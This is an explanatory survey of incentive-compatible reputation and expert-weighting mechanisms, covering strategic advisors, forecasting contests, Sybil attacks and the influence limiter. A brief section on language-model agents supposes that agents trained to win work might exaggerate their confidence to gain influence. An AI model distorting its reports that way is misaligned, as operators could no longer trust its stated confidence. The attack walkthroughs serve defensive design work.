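Buyers may doubt an advisor's motives as well as its ability. Sobel's model concerns an advisor who may secretly want something different from the person it advises. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended it to people with inside information about an asset, whose announcements can move its price. Inside information is imperfect, so a misleading tip may look like an honest mistake, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain of it. In the deterrence inequality, this noise keeps p low.

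Both models assume that advisors with good motives tell the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped that assumption and found that good advisors may lie too. In his example, a social scientist who isn't racist advises a policymaker, and on one issue her honest recommendation is the same as that of many racists. If she gives it, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and will pay less attention to her later advice. She may therefore lie now, for the policymaker's benefit, so that the policymaker will listen to her later.

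A similar calculation applies to an advisor who has honest praise for a seller. Suppose that one advisor in five secretly works for s4 and always praises it, and that the others report honest impressions, which are right 80% of the time. A buyer therefore begins with a belief of 0.80 that b3 is independent. What happens to that belief depends on the report and the delivery:

| b3's report | Delivery | Buyer's belief that b3 is independent |
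|---|---|---|
| Praise | Good | 0.76 |
| Praise | Bad | 0.44 |
| Criticism | Good | 1.00 |
| Criticism | Bad | 1.00 |

b3 loses a little standing even if it praises s4 and turns out to be right. Criticism clears it of suspicion even if it turns out to be wrong. An honest advisor who cares enough about its standing will therefore criticise a seller it believes to be good. In this example the secret employees are naive, because they always praise s4. Cleverer ones would sometimes criticise it to gain trust, so criticism would no longer prove independence, but in Morris's model praise still lowers an advisor's reputation and criticism still raises it.

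If the current decision matters enough to the buyer, and the advisor cares about the buyer, there is an equilibrium in which a good advisor tells the truth. If the decision matters little enough, concern for reputation prevents the advisor from conveying any information in any equilibrium.

An earlier version of the paper, Morris (1997), considered which kinds of bad advisor make good ones lie:

| The bad advisors buyers worry about | A good advisor's reputation gains from |
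|---|---|
| Well informed, and always favour one side | Lying when the truth happens to favour that side |
| Poorly informed but honest | Lying when the truth would be very surprising |
| Poorly informed, and always favour one side | Possibly telling the truth |
| Well informed, with interests opposed to the buyer's | Telling the truth |

This suggests that widespread ballot stuffing does damage beyond the false reports themselves, because it makes honest praise look suspicious. Bad-mouthing should do the same to honest criticism. A platform can reduce the problem by establishing an advisor's independence separately, such as by checking for business ties to the seller, so that advisors no longer have to demonstrate it through their reports.

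### Advisors who won't say "I don't know"

Sometimes an advisor has no information, and the honest answer is to say so. Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, modelled why experts rarely do. Their experts are either competent or incompetent, and each knows which. Some questions are answerable and others aren't. A competent expert learns the answer if there is one, and otherwise learns that the question is unanswerable. An incompetent expert learns nothing. An expert with no answer may therefore be incompetent, or may be competent but facing an unanswerable question.

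Suppose that 60% of experts are competent and 30% of questions are answerable. An expert who says "I don't know" is then competent with probability 0.51, down from 0.60, so admitting ignorance lowers its reputation somewhat. If nobody checks its answer, it may as well guess.

Backus and Little found that checking the outcome doesn't stop experts from guessing when they don't know the answer. A wrong guess and "I don't know" both show that the expert lacked the answer, and a competent expert with an impossible question can guess no better than an incompetent one. Either response therefore lowers the expert's reputation to 0.51, while a correct guess makes the expert look competent. If both answers are equally likely, guessing gives an expected reputation of at least 0.76, so every expert without an answer will guess.

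This result depends on the assumption that two experts who face the same incentives behave the same way. Without it, a decision maker could treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence, and fear of this might make experts honest. Backus and Little considered that threat unreasonable, but reported that their main conclusions hold in a less clear-cut form without the assumption.

Experts become more willing to admit ignorance if the decision maker later learns whether the question was answerable. A competent expert facing an impossible question then has nothing to fear, since the check will support it. An incompetent expert has to take a chance, because it doesn't know whether the question was answerable. In the example, its options are:

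| What the incompetent expert says | Reputation if answerable (30%) | Reputation if not (70%) | Expected reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| A guess | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

So even the incompetent expert admits ignorance. If half of all questions were answerable, admitting ignorance would be worth 0.30 and guessing 0.50, and some incompetent experts would guess. Everyone is honest if the share of answerable questions is at most c/(1 + c), where c is the share of competent experts. This limit is 0.375 when c = 0.6 and never exceeds one half. The result also requires experts to care at least slightly about the decision, because otherwise those who know the answer have no reason to reveal it.

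Beyond the limit, incompetent experts guess more often as more questions become answerable. With c = 0.6, half of them guess when half of all questions are answerable, and all of them guess once the share reaches 62.5%. At that point, "I don't know" is a sign of competence, because only competent experts say it. Making more questions answerable can worsen decisions, because it mixes more guesses in with the good advice.

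For advice about sellers, the corresponding check is whether s4 had enough of a sales record for anyone to judge it when b2 asked. A platform could often check this from its own data. It could also check whether b3 had ever bought from s4, which would directly expose b3's guesses, although Backus and Little's model doesn't include such a check.

Rewarding agents for answering weakens such checks. Abdel Wahab and colleagues let an agent decline to answer, without losing credibility, if its own data can't support an accurate recommendation. But each answer lets the agent ask at least one more question, even if it has no credibility, so an agent that needs advice has a reason to guess.

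## Giving more weight to advisors with a good record

A buyer who consults several advisors can combine their opinions, giving each advisor more weight as its record improves and less as it worsens. Gaur and colleagues do this with the weight 1 − e^(−κζ), but they don't prove that the combined opinion will be good or that honest advisors will gain the most weight. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1990s as "prediction with expert advice" and have proved both properties for some weighting rules.

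In the standard setting, each advisor states a probability in every round, such as the chance that s4 will deliver as promised. The buyer combines the reports, and then everyone sees what happened. An advisor's quadratic loss is the square of the gap between its report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A report of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 if s4 delivers and 0.64 if it doesn't. This is the quadratic scoring rule in another form, so an advisor minimizes its expected loss by stating its true belief.

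### Multiplicative weights

The classic rule has three steps:

1. Give every advisor a weight of 1.
2. In each round, divide each advisor's weight by the total to get its share. Then either average the reports using these shares, or pick one advisor at random, with probability equal to its share, and follow it.
3. After the event, multiply each advisor's weight by 1 − η × loss.

The learning rate, η (eta), is a number up to 0.5. A higher rate makes the weights respond faster to each result.

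Suppose s4 delivers nine times out of ten. Of ten advisors, four honestly report 0.9 every time and six liars report 0.1. The combined forecast starts at 0.42. If η is 0.5, then after ten purchases, nine of them good, the liars' share of the total weight has fallen from 60% to 2.4% and the forecast is 0.88. If η is 0.1, the liars still hold 43% of the weight. With the same six liars, the majority filter rejected every honest advisor. Multiplicative weights avoid this because they depend on how accurate each advisor's forecasts have been, not on how many others agree.

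*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the guarantee behind the rule. If a buyer uses it to choose one of K advisors at random each round, the buyer's expected total loss is at most (1 + η) times the best advisor's total loss, plus ln(K)/η. The buyer's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single advisor, which it can identify only afterwards. With a suitable η, the expected regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √(T ln K), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Computer scientists call such a rule "no-regret". Consulting 100 advisors instead of ten raises this bound on regret by only 41%.

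The guarantee holds for any sequence of events and reports, even if most advisors are lying, as long as one of them is good. This works well with advisors that don't try to influence their weights, such as weather models or buyers who say what they think. But the guarantee only compares the buyer with the best advisor's reports. If advisors distort their reports to gain weight, the buyer may match that advisor's results and still do much worse than by following the best of the advisors' actual beliefs.

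### How a lie can raise an advisor's share

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) showed in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that advisors can gain from such distortions. In their example, one advisor believes that an event has probability 0.5 and the others all report 0. Suppose b3 is that advisor and has four rivals, all five start with equal weights, and η is 0.5. The table compares an honest report with the best lie.

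| b3's report | Share if the event happens | Share if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30.4% | 17.9% | 24.19% |
| 0.58 | 31.3% | 17.2% | 24.26% |

b3 does better by saying more than 0.5 because weights are relative. If the event happens, its four rivals lose half their weight, and each unit of b3's weight becomes a larger part of the total. If it doesn't happen, the rivals lose nothing and a unit is worth less. Honesty gives b3 the highest expected number of units, but b3 does better to have slightly fewer on average and more of them when they are worth most.

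The gain in this example is tiny. At η = 0.1, the best report would be 0.515. With many rivals, the best report approaches 1/(2 − η), which is 0.53 at η = 0.1 and 0.67 at η = 0.5. Freeman and colleagues also pointed out that such a rule makes advisors work out what the others will say, which takes effort they could have spent on the forecast.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assumed that advisors care about their weight before the buyer divides it by the total. Under that assumption, multiplicative weights with quadratic loss is incentive compatible. Freeman and colleagues argued that it is more realistic to assume advisors care about their share of the total weight, because doubling everybody's weight changes nobody's influence.

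The choice of loss matters even if advisors care only about their own weight. With absolute loss, the size of the gap instead of its square, an advisor does best by reporting 0 or 1, whichever is nearer its belief. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's example, one advisor thinks an event has a 49% chance and another is certain of it. Their average belief clearly favours the event, but the first reports 0 and the second reports 1, so the buyer sees a tie. Yu and Singh's rule, which multiplies an advisor's weight by 1 minus half the gap between its rating and the buyer's, has the same flaw. If the buyer's rating will be either 0 or 1, an advisor who thinks 1 has a 60% chance keeps 76% of its weight on average by reporting 0.6 and 80% by reporting 1.

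These distortions can increase the buyer's loss. If the buyer uses absolute loss and always backs the side with more weight, its total loss over a long run is at most about twice the best advisor's when advisors are honest. When advisors want weight, it can be at least four times the best advisor's. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found an incentive-compatible rule that keeps this loss to at most 3.41 times the best advisor's, and a randomized one that keeps it to 2.62 times. They also proved that no natural rule can make regret vanish under absolute loss when advisors are selfish.

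Statisticians had found the basic problem much earlier. Bayarri and DeGroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, considered experts who report predictions to a decision maker, who updates each expert's weight after seeing the result. They showed that an expert who wants a large weight does not always do best by reporting its honest belief. They also identified the only ways of valuing weight under which honesty is always best.

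### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues solved the problem for advisors who look one round ahead with a rule they called the Weighted-Score Update:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

The weights start at 1/K each and always add up to 1, so the buyer never has to divide by the total. Suppose three advisors start with equal weights, η is 0.1 and the event happens:

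| Report | Loss | Loss minus average | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.27 | 0.342 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.335 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | +0.33 | 0.322 |

The weighted average loss is 0.31. Advisors who did better than that gain weight, and the one who did worse pays for their gains.

The rule grew out of a kind of betting pool. Each advisor stakes a fraction η of its weight on its forecast. It gets back more than it staked if its loss is below the average and less if its loss is above. The stake is only a fraction because an advisor that staked everything could lose nearly all its weight on one bad forecast and take a long time to recover.

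The rule is incentive compatible because an advisor's report affects its new weight only through its own loss, and the new weight falls linearly as that loss rises. The other advisors' losses are added separately, so they don't change the size of this effect. The advisor's own loss also enters the average, but only in proportion to its weight, so a lower loss always raises its new weight. An honest report has the lowest expected quadratic loss and therefore gives the highest expected new weight. In the example with four rivals and η at 0.5, b3 can expect a share of 22.00% if it reports honestly and 21.95% if it reports 0.58.

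With η set to √(ln K / T), the regret is at most 2√(T ln K), which is the same order as for multiplicative weights. The proof uses the fact that the best advisor's weight starts at 1/K and can never exceed 1. Each time the advisor's loss is below the weighted average, its weight grows by a factor that depends on the margin. If its loss stayed well below the average, it would soon hold nearly all the weight, and the average would then be almost the same as its own loss.

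The bound is weak over short periods. With ten advisors and 267 rounds, it is 49.6, or 0.19 per round, while a buyer who ignored every advisor and always predicted 0.5 would lose only 0.25 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.03 per round.

Quadratic loss allows better guarantees if advisors are honest. Hedge, a version of multiplicative weights that multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), can then average the reports and keep its regret within a constant multiple of ln K, however many rounds there are. Freeman and colleagues didn't find an incentive-compatible rule that matches this bound.

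### Advisors who plan ahead

An advisor who cares about its weight two rounds from now can still gain by lying under the Weighted-Score Update. In Freeman and colleagues' example, two advisors start with equal weights. One believes the probability of the event is 0.7 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, and the other believes it is 0.4 and then 0. The first advisor expects to outscore its rival by more in the second round, and that will raise its weight most if the two weights are still nearly equal. So it moves its first report towards its rival's, which makes a large early change in the weights less likely.

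Even at η = 0.5, the advisor's best first report is about 0.694 instead of 0.7, which raises its expected final share by about four millionths. Freeman and colleagues left open whether other cases offer a larger gain.

The incentive to lie is much stronger when a site rewards only the advisor with the highest total score. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice gives it a probability of 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the event happens, Bob has the highest score, and if it doesn't, Charlie does. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she has no chance of winning. If she says 0 or 1 instead, she wins half the time.

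Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest without some randomness can always make honesty strictly better than lying. Their solution, the event lottery, or ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and awards one point. With n forecasters, each has the following chance of winning the point:

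(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

The score here is 1 minus the quadratic loss. The forecaster with the most points at the end wins the prize. For Alice, the chances of winning the point are:

| Alice's report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| 1 | 47.0% | 13.7% | 30.3% |

Bob and Charlie each win the point 30.7% of the time on average, so Alice is now the favourite.

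A better expected score on an event raises a forecaster's chance of winning that event's point and lowers every rival's chance equally. This is true of each event separately, so forecasters have the best chance of finishing first if they report honestly on every event. The argument assumes that the outcome of one event doesn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Dividing each score by the total would also produce valid lottery chances, but Witkowski and colleagues showed that it distorts reports, for the same reason that multiplicative weights do. Subtracting the average of the other forecasters' scores from each forecaster's score avoids this distortion.

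The lottery throws away much of the information in the scores. After 100 events like the one in the example, Alice would have more points than Bob only about 83% of the time. The problem gets worse with more forecasters. If one perfect forecaster competes with 99 who are always completely wrong, the perfect one wins the point only 2% of the time, and each of the others wins it just under 1%.

### How many events it takes

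Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many events a contest needs to pick a forecaster who is nearly as accurate as the best. For a fixed level of accuracy, ELF needs a number of events proportional to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. They also showed that an ordinary learning rule needs only about log(n)/ε² events, where ε is how much worse than the best the winner may be. A contest in which everyone is honest needs a number of the same order.

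The learning rule is a type of follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of rules that choose shares to maximize the total score minus a penalty for moving away from equal shares. One choice of penalty gives Hedge's form of multiplicative weights. Because of the penalty, no single report can change the shares very much. An advisor's expected share is therefore almost a straight-line function of its score, and the advisor can't gain by reporting something far from its belief.

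Frongillo and colleagues proved that under multiplicative weights, any report more than 4η from the advisor's belief is strictly worse than some other report, whatever the other advisors say. They call this approximate truthfulness. It is stronger than a bound on the gain from lying, because an advisor who gains little by lying might still tell a large lie. The distortion can be much smaller than the limit. At η = 0.1 the limit is 0.4, but in the example of b3 and its four rivals, the best report under Hedge is 0.515.

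The table applies their formulas to a contest that must, with 95% probability, pick a forecaster whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

| Forecasters | Highest score, if all were honest | Multiplicative weights | ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 166,000 | 444,000 |
| 442 | 1,800 | 196,000 | 2.3 million |

The 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events, far too few events for either guarantee to apply. The numbers in the table are sufficient for the proofs, but real contests may need far fewer. With ten forecasters, ELF has the better guarantee because the constants in the multiplicative-weights formula are large. At the settings used here, multiplicative weights keep forecasters' reports within 0.01 of their beliefs.

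The same result covers a buyer who updates weights every round. Suppose advisors value being chosen in any mix of future rounds and never make a report that is strictly worse than another. Then multiplicative weights have regret of at most 2√(10T ln K), measured against the best advisor's beliefs. This bound is about three times the one for the Weighted-Score Update, which assumes advisors look only one round ahead. Frongillo and colleagues warned that advisors may still waste effort looking for small gains. A smaller η reduces those gains but slows learning.

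*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gave the first rule that combines no regret with exact honesty for advisors who plan ahead. The rule adapts ELF into a lottery for penalty points, which advisors want to avoid. For each past event, it picks one advisor at random and gives that advisor a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. The buyer follows the advisor with the fewest points. The rule redraws all the past lotteries before every round, so advisors can't plan around earlier draws.

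The regret grows roughly with √(TK) instead of √(T ln K). With 100 advisors, that makes it about five times as large, not counting an extra factor of log T. The regret is larger because the rule uses only one advisor's loss from each event. Giving every advisor its own lottery would use all the losses, but those lotteries would depend on the same outcome, so the rule would no longer be exactly truthful. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful rule can do better than √(TK), but they haven't proved it.

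### Tests on football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested these rules on forecasts from a contest run by FiveThirtyEight, an American site known for its election and sports predictions. Members of the public estimated each team's chance of winning in every National Football League game of the 2018–2019 and 2019–2020 seasons, which had 267 games each. More than 15,000 people took part each season, but only 302 in the first and 375 in the second made a forecast for every game. For each group size, the researchers drew ten random groups from these people and ran each rule 50 times on every group.

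The Weighted-Score Update did almost exactly as well as multiplicative weights, whether the buyer followed one forecaster at random or averaged their reports. Hedge beat both. Freeman and colleagues also tested ELF-X, a modified ELF that is exactly truthful for advisors who plan ahead. Its regret per game seemed to shrink over the season, but it did worse than the Weighted-Score Update, especially with large groups. They concluded that the Weighted-Score Update is probably the better choice in practice even if advisors plan ahead, because they found such small gains from lying.

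The test shows that a buyer gives up little accuracy by using an honest rule instead of ordinary multiplicative weights. It couldn't measure whether honest rules produce more honest reports, because every rule processed the same forecasts. Nobody knows how closely those forecasts matched what the forecasters believed, and the contest's public leaderboard gave forecasters a reason to exaggerate like Alice.

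The researchers also ran a simulation with 50 advisors and 2,500 rounds, in which the best group of advisors changed halfway through. All the rules that averaged the reports did better than any single advisor, because the advisors' errors cancelled out. ELF-X had shifted weight to the early leaders more slowly than the other rules, so it briefly did better than them after the change. Regret measures only the gap to the best single advisor, so a buyer with several independent advisors may do much better than the regret bound suggests.

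### Asking one advisor, or several

So far the buyer has seen every advisor's report. If it can ask only one advisor per round, it doesn't learn how the others would have done. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after a gambler choosing between slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) gives the example of a television station that invites one weather forecaster a day, where each forecaster wants to be invited back.

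Freeman and colleagues adapted their rule to this case by dividing the chosen advisor's loss by the probability of choosing that advisor. Losses from rarely chosen advisors therefore count for more, and the estimates are correct on average. The buyer also picks an advisor at random in a small share of rounds, which keeps these corrections from becoming too large. Gaur and colleagues also have the buyer try strangers with a small probability.

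The table shows how quickly regret grows under the rules that came out of this work, leaving out constants.

| Rule | How far ahead advisors may look | Regret grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues, 2020 | One round | T^(2/3) × (K ln K)^(1/3) |
| Zimmert and Marinov, 2024 | One round | √(KT ln K) |
| Komiyama and colleagues, 2025 | Any number of rounds | T^(2/3) × K^(1/3) × log T |

Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so the difference matters to a buyer who asks often. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, showed that the 2020 rule's regret can be as bad as T^(2/3), so a better proof could not improve its guarantee. Zimmert and Marinov changed the rule. They subtracted a small correction from each estimated loss, which made the update closer to Hedge while keeping it a linear function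 of the loss. This brought the regret close to the best possible for honest advisors.

Komiyama and colleagues' version picks an advisor at random in some rounds and updates its scores only from those rounds. In the other rounds, it relies on those scores. This keeps advisors honest no matter how far ahead they plan, but it discards most of the evidence.

Buyers may also want to pick several advisors at once. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, considered a buyer who picks m advisors out of K each round. One could treat every possible group as a single advisor and use the Weighted-Score Update, but choosing 5 out of 100 gives more than 75 million groups. They proposed two faster methods:

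- The buyer adds random noise to each advisor's total loss and picks the m advisors with the lowest results. Reports stay close to beliefs if the noise has the right shape. The familiar bell curve doesn't work, but the Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, does.
- The buyer runs m copies of the Weighted-Score Update, each of which picks one advisor. The rule credits each pick for what it adds to the earlier ones. This method is exactly truthful for advisors who look one round ahead, but its regret bound is higher by a factor of about √m.

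The second method also works when a buyer needs only one of its advisors to be right. In that case, two advisors who always give the same advice together receive little more credit than one would alone, because the second adds little value.

Sadeghi and Fazel tested both methods on FiveThirtyEight's 2022–2023 season of 284 games. They picked 5 forecasters at a time from groups of 20 or 100, and the two methods had similar regret. They imitated dishonesty under the first method by adding random errors to the forecasts. This is a milder test than real strategic behaviour, where advisors might all skew their reports in the same direction.

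### Weighting language-model agents

MiniRep (2026) and the 2025 credibility-scoring system for language-model agents also give more influence to agents with better records. The proofs about weight-seeking advisors don't cover either of them. The credibility-scoring system allows for adversaries that want the group to reach a wrong answer, but they are a different problem from agents that distort their answers to gain influence.

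In MiniRep, an agent's new score is a linear function of the latest feedback, so if that feedback came from a proper scoring rule, an agent who wanted a high score would do best by being honest. This would no longer hold if an operator divided the scores by their total or sent all the work to the top agent. The risk is greatest for agents whose developers train them to win more work, since training could lead them to exaggerate their confidence even if nobody intended it.

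### What the proofs assume

All these rules require the buyer to observe outcomes soon enough to update the weights. Football games and weather meet this condition, but a seller's reliability can be observed only if somebody buys. If b2 believes a false warning and doesn't buy, it may never find out that the warning was false, which is also a problem in TRAVOS. Most of the proofs also assume that advisors' beliefs are fixed, so they don't cover cases where b3 changes its mind about s4 after learning what b7 thinks. The proof for the single-event version of ELF does cover such cases.

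The most important assumption is that advisors care about their weight but not about the effects of their advice. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention Boutilier's work on experts who have a stake in the decision, but their own model leaves such experts out, so it doesn't cover a rival or ally of s4, who has a stake in every report.

Such an advisor has little reason to be honest under these rules. Under the Weighted-Score Update, a lie lowers an advisor's expected weight by η × weight × (1 − weight) × the square of the difference between the report and the true belief. With three equally weighted advisors and η at 0.1, an advisor who reports 0.8 instead of a true belief of 0.5 loses 0.2% of the total weight. With ten equally weighted advisors and η set for 10,000 rounds, the same lie loses the advisor about 0.01%. An advisor could easily gain more than that from a lie that brings in a single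 sale, and one who has built up a large weight through honest reports can give up some of it to lie about an expensive purchase.

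## Limiting what a trusted advisor can do with that trust

If opinion weights ignore the value of a sale, an advisor can earn trust on small sales and then lie about a large one. The Beta formula also has this weakness. Suppose b3 reports honestly on 20 sales worth 10 each and earns an advisor reputation of 21/22, or 0.95. It then lies about a sale worth 2,000, ten times the value of all the earlier sales combined. Its reputation falls only to 21/23, or 0.91. If the system counted each unit of money as one report, the same lie would lower b3's reputation to 0.09.

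Delayed feedback gives b3 another opportunity to exploit buyers' trust. Suppose buyers need 14 days to find out whether advice was good, and b3 advises ten buyers a day. It is honest for 45 days and then lies for 15. During the first 14 days of lying, results come in only from its earlier honest reports, so its reputation holds up while it misleads 140 buyers. Even after all the results are in, b3 has 450 honest reports and 150 lies, which gives it a score of 0.75.

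b3 can also open extra accounts that vouch for each other, which researchers call a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that uses identities A, B and C to report good dealings with its own identity D. If D has no other reports, those three raise its Beta score from 0.50 to 0.80, and 30 would raise it to 0.97. If the system judges advisors by whether they agree with one another, A, B and C also look reliable.

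This already happens in the ERC-8004 registries for AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) identified feedback that probably came from fake accounts and recalculated the scores without it. Among Ethereum agents that had both suspect and other feedback, the median score fell by 15.9 points. The inflation was concentrated among agents that offered real services, which are the ones clients are most likely to choose. *AgentValve* cites measurements in which removing the suspect reviewers left about 16%, 78% and 87% of rated agents on the three blockchains with no feedback.

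### Smart cheaters against published models

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested plans like these against five trust models. The cheaters were sellers, and the buyers always reported honestly, which gave the models the best possible advice. An advisor could use most of the same plans, because its record also builds up from past behaviour.

The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers and ran for 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random on half their sales, and a third followed a plan. Buyers learned after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them. An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit, while a seller who cheated shipped nothing and kept the full price. The table shows the average cheater's profit over the last 500 days as a percentage of the average honest seller's.

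| Trust model | Cheats at random | 45 honest days, then 15 of cheating | Honest on small sales, cheats on large | Cheats, then takes a new name | Many accounts | Several cheating plans at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen (own experience only) | 122% | 139% | 146% | 5,573% | 332% | 6,765% |
| Beta | 63% | 59% | 126% | 229% | 307% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 225% | 310% | 318% | 613% |
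| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 200% | 263% | 492% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 35% | 292% | 521% | 578% |

Most of the models made random cheating unprofitable, and that was the attack their designers usually tested. Every model failed against several of the planned strategies. Kerr and Cohen chose the cheaters' settings arbitrarily and didn't tune them, so a careful attacker might do better. Their market was harsh, with two thirds of the sellers trying to cheat or game the system. Kerr and Cohen defended this by arguing that more sellers will cheat if cheating is profitable.

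The sellers with many accounts delivered everything they sold. They gained only because a buyer choosing at random between ten unknown accounts, nine of them run by one seller, picks that seller 90% of the time. A buyer looking for advice has the same problem, and if the nine accounts are lying, the buyer has only a 10% chance of finding the honest advisor.

TRAVOS did worse than the plain Beta system against most of the planned strategies. Every buyer in this market was honest, so discounting unproven advisors only delayed useful warnings. A TRAVOS buyer also stops consulting others once it has enough experience of a seller, so it noticed that the seller had changed only after being cheated itself.

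Basic Trunits, an earlier proposal by Kerr and Cohen, requires a seller to hold enough "trust units" to cover each sale. The operator sets them aside until the buyer reports, and the seller loses them if it cheated. Because the number of units depends on the value of the sale, building a reputation on small sales doesn't help much with large ones. But a seller with steady honest sales eventually has more units than it needs, so it can cheat and lose only the surplus.

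### The influence limiter

Instead of trying to identify liars, Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, limited the harm any advisor can do. They designed their method for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to suggest films, books or websites, but it works the same way for advice about sellers. The system keeps a separate reputation for each advisor with each buyer:

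1. Every advisor starts with a tiny reputation, c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it is willing to accept from them.
2. Advisors report one after another. Each report moves the prediction part of the way towards the advisor's figure. The fraction is the advisor's reputation, up to a maximum of 1.
3. When the buyer reports what happened, the system calculates how much smaller the quadratic loss of the advisor's figure was than the loss of the prediction before its report.
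4. The system multiplies this improvement by the fraction from step 2 and adds it to the advisor's reputation. If the advisor's figure was worse, the improvement is negative and the reputation falls.

Suppose the predicted probability that s4 will deliver is 0.5, and b3, whose reputation is 0.1, reports 0.9. The prediction then moves a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 0.9, to 0.54.

| | s4 delivers | s4 doesn't deliver |
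|---|---|---|
| Loss of the earlier prediction, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss of b3's figure, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Improvement | 0.24 | −0.56 |
| b3's new reputation | 0.124 | 0.044 |
| Loss of the new prediction, 0.54 | 0.212 | 0.292 |

If s4 doesn't deliver, b3 adds 0.042 to b2's loss and loses 0.056 in reputation. If s4 delivers, b3 reduces b2's loss by 0.038 but gains only 0.024 in reputation. The penalty is never smaller than the harm, and the reward is never larger than the benefit, because quadratic loss rises more steeply as a prediction gets further from the truth.

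A reputation can't fall below zero, since the most an advisor can lose on one report is the reputation it has. An advisor's total harm can therefore exceed its total help by no more than the c/n it started with, so n fake accounts can do at most c of net damage, however many purchases b2 makes. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, each account starts at 0.001, and together they can add at most 1 to b2's total loss, which is the difference in loss between one completely wrong prediction and one exactly right prediction.

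The bound doesn't require an honest majority. Fake accounts gain nothing by vouching for each other, because only b2's experience changes their reputations, and an account that repeats the current prediction also gains nothing. Honest advisors have no reason to distort their reports. If b3 believes the probability is 0.9, its reputation rises by 0.016 on average if it reports 0.9 and by 0.015 if it reports 1. Resnick and Sami point out in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* that an advisor who wants as much influence as possible should therefore rate honestly.

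### Why protection costs information

The limiter also ignores most of what a genuine newcomer says. Suppose b3 always reports 0.9 or 0.1 when the prediction is 0.5, and is right nine times out of ten. Each correct report multiplies its reputation by 1.24 and each wrong one by 0.44, so its reputation typically grows by about 12% per report. Starting from 0.001, b3 needs about 62 reports to reach full influence. If the operator wanted to withstand a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, b3 would need about 124, because each doubling of n adds about six reports.

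Resnick and Sami proved that the information the limiter discards from each genuine rater, measured by the extra error in the predictions, is at most proportional to log(n/c), where n is the number of fake accounts and c is the limit on the total damage they can do. They also proved that any recommender that keeps the damage below c must, in the worst case, discard an amount proportional to log(n/c) from each genuine rater, so no other method can do much better. For a fixed c, this loss grows logarithmically with n.

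Some fake accounts will build a good record by luck. If an attacker opens 1,000 accounts that guess at random between "good" and "bad", about one of them will be right 10 times in a row. With a million accounts, about one will be right 20 times in a row. A system that gave full influence to anyone with 10 correct reports would sometimes give it to a guesser. To be safe, it has to wait longer before giving anyone full influence, including genuine experts, because it can't yet tell them from lucky guessers. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, the wait never ends and the system has to ignore everybody.

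The number of accounts an attacker can afford therefore matters a great deal. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, argues that limits on how fast reputation can grow work only if identities cost something. He also reviews two older results. Douceur showed that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities can't prevent fake accounts under realistic conditions. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation rule, one that treats all accounts alike and uses only the pattern of reports, can be immune to them. An attacker can copy the entire network with fake accounts, and a symmetric rule must give the copy of the best-rated account the same score as the original.

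Asymmetric rules can do better by starting from accounts that a buyer already trusts. The influence limiter does this by relying only on the buyer's own experience. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead traces payments from a buyer's trusted network to the providers that AI agents pay for services. One of its three rules calculates the largest flow that could pass along these payment links, each of which has a limited capacity. Opening more accounts beyond a low-capacity link doesn't increase the flow. Across 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost attackers 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard rule based on similarity between buyers. However, payment records show only that buyers made purchases, not whether they were satisfied.

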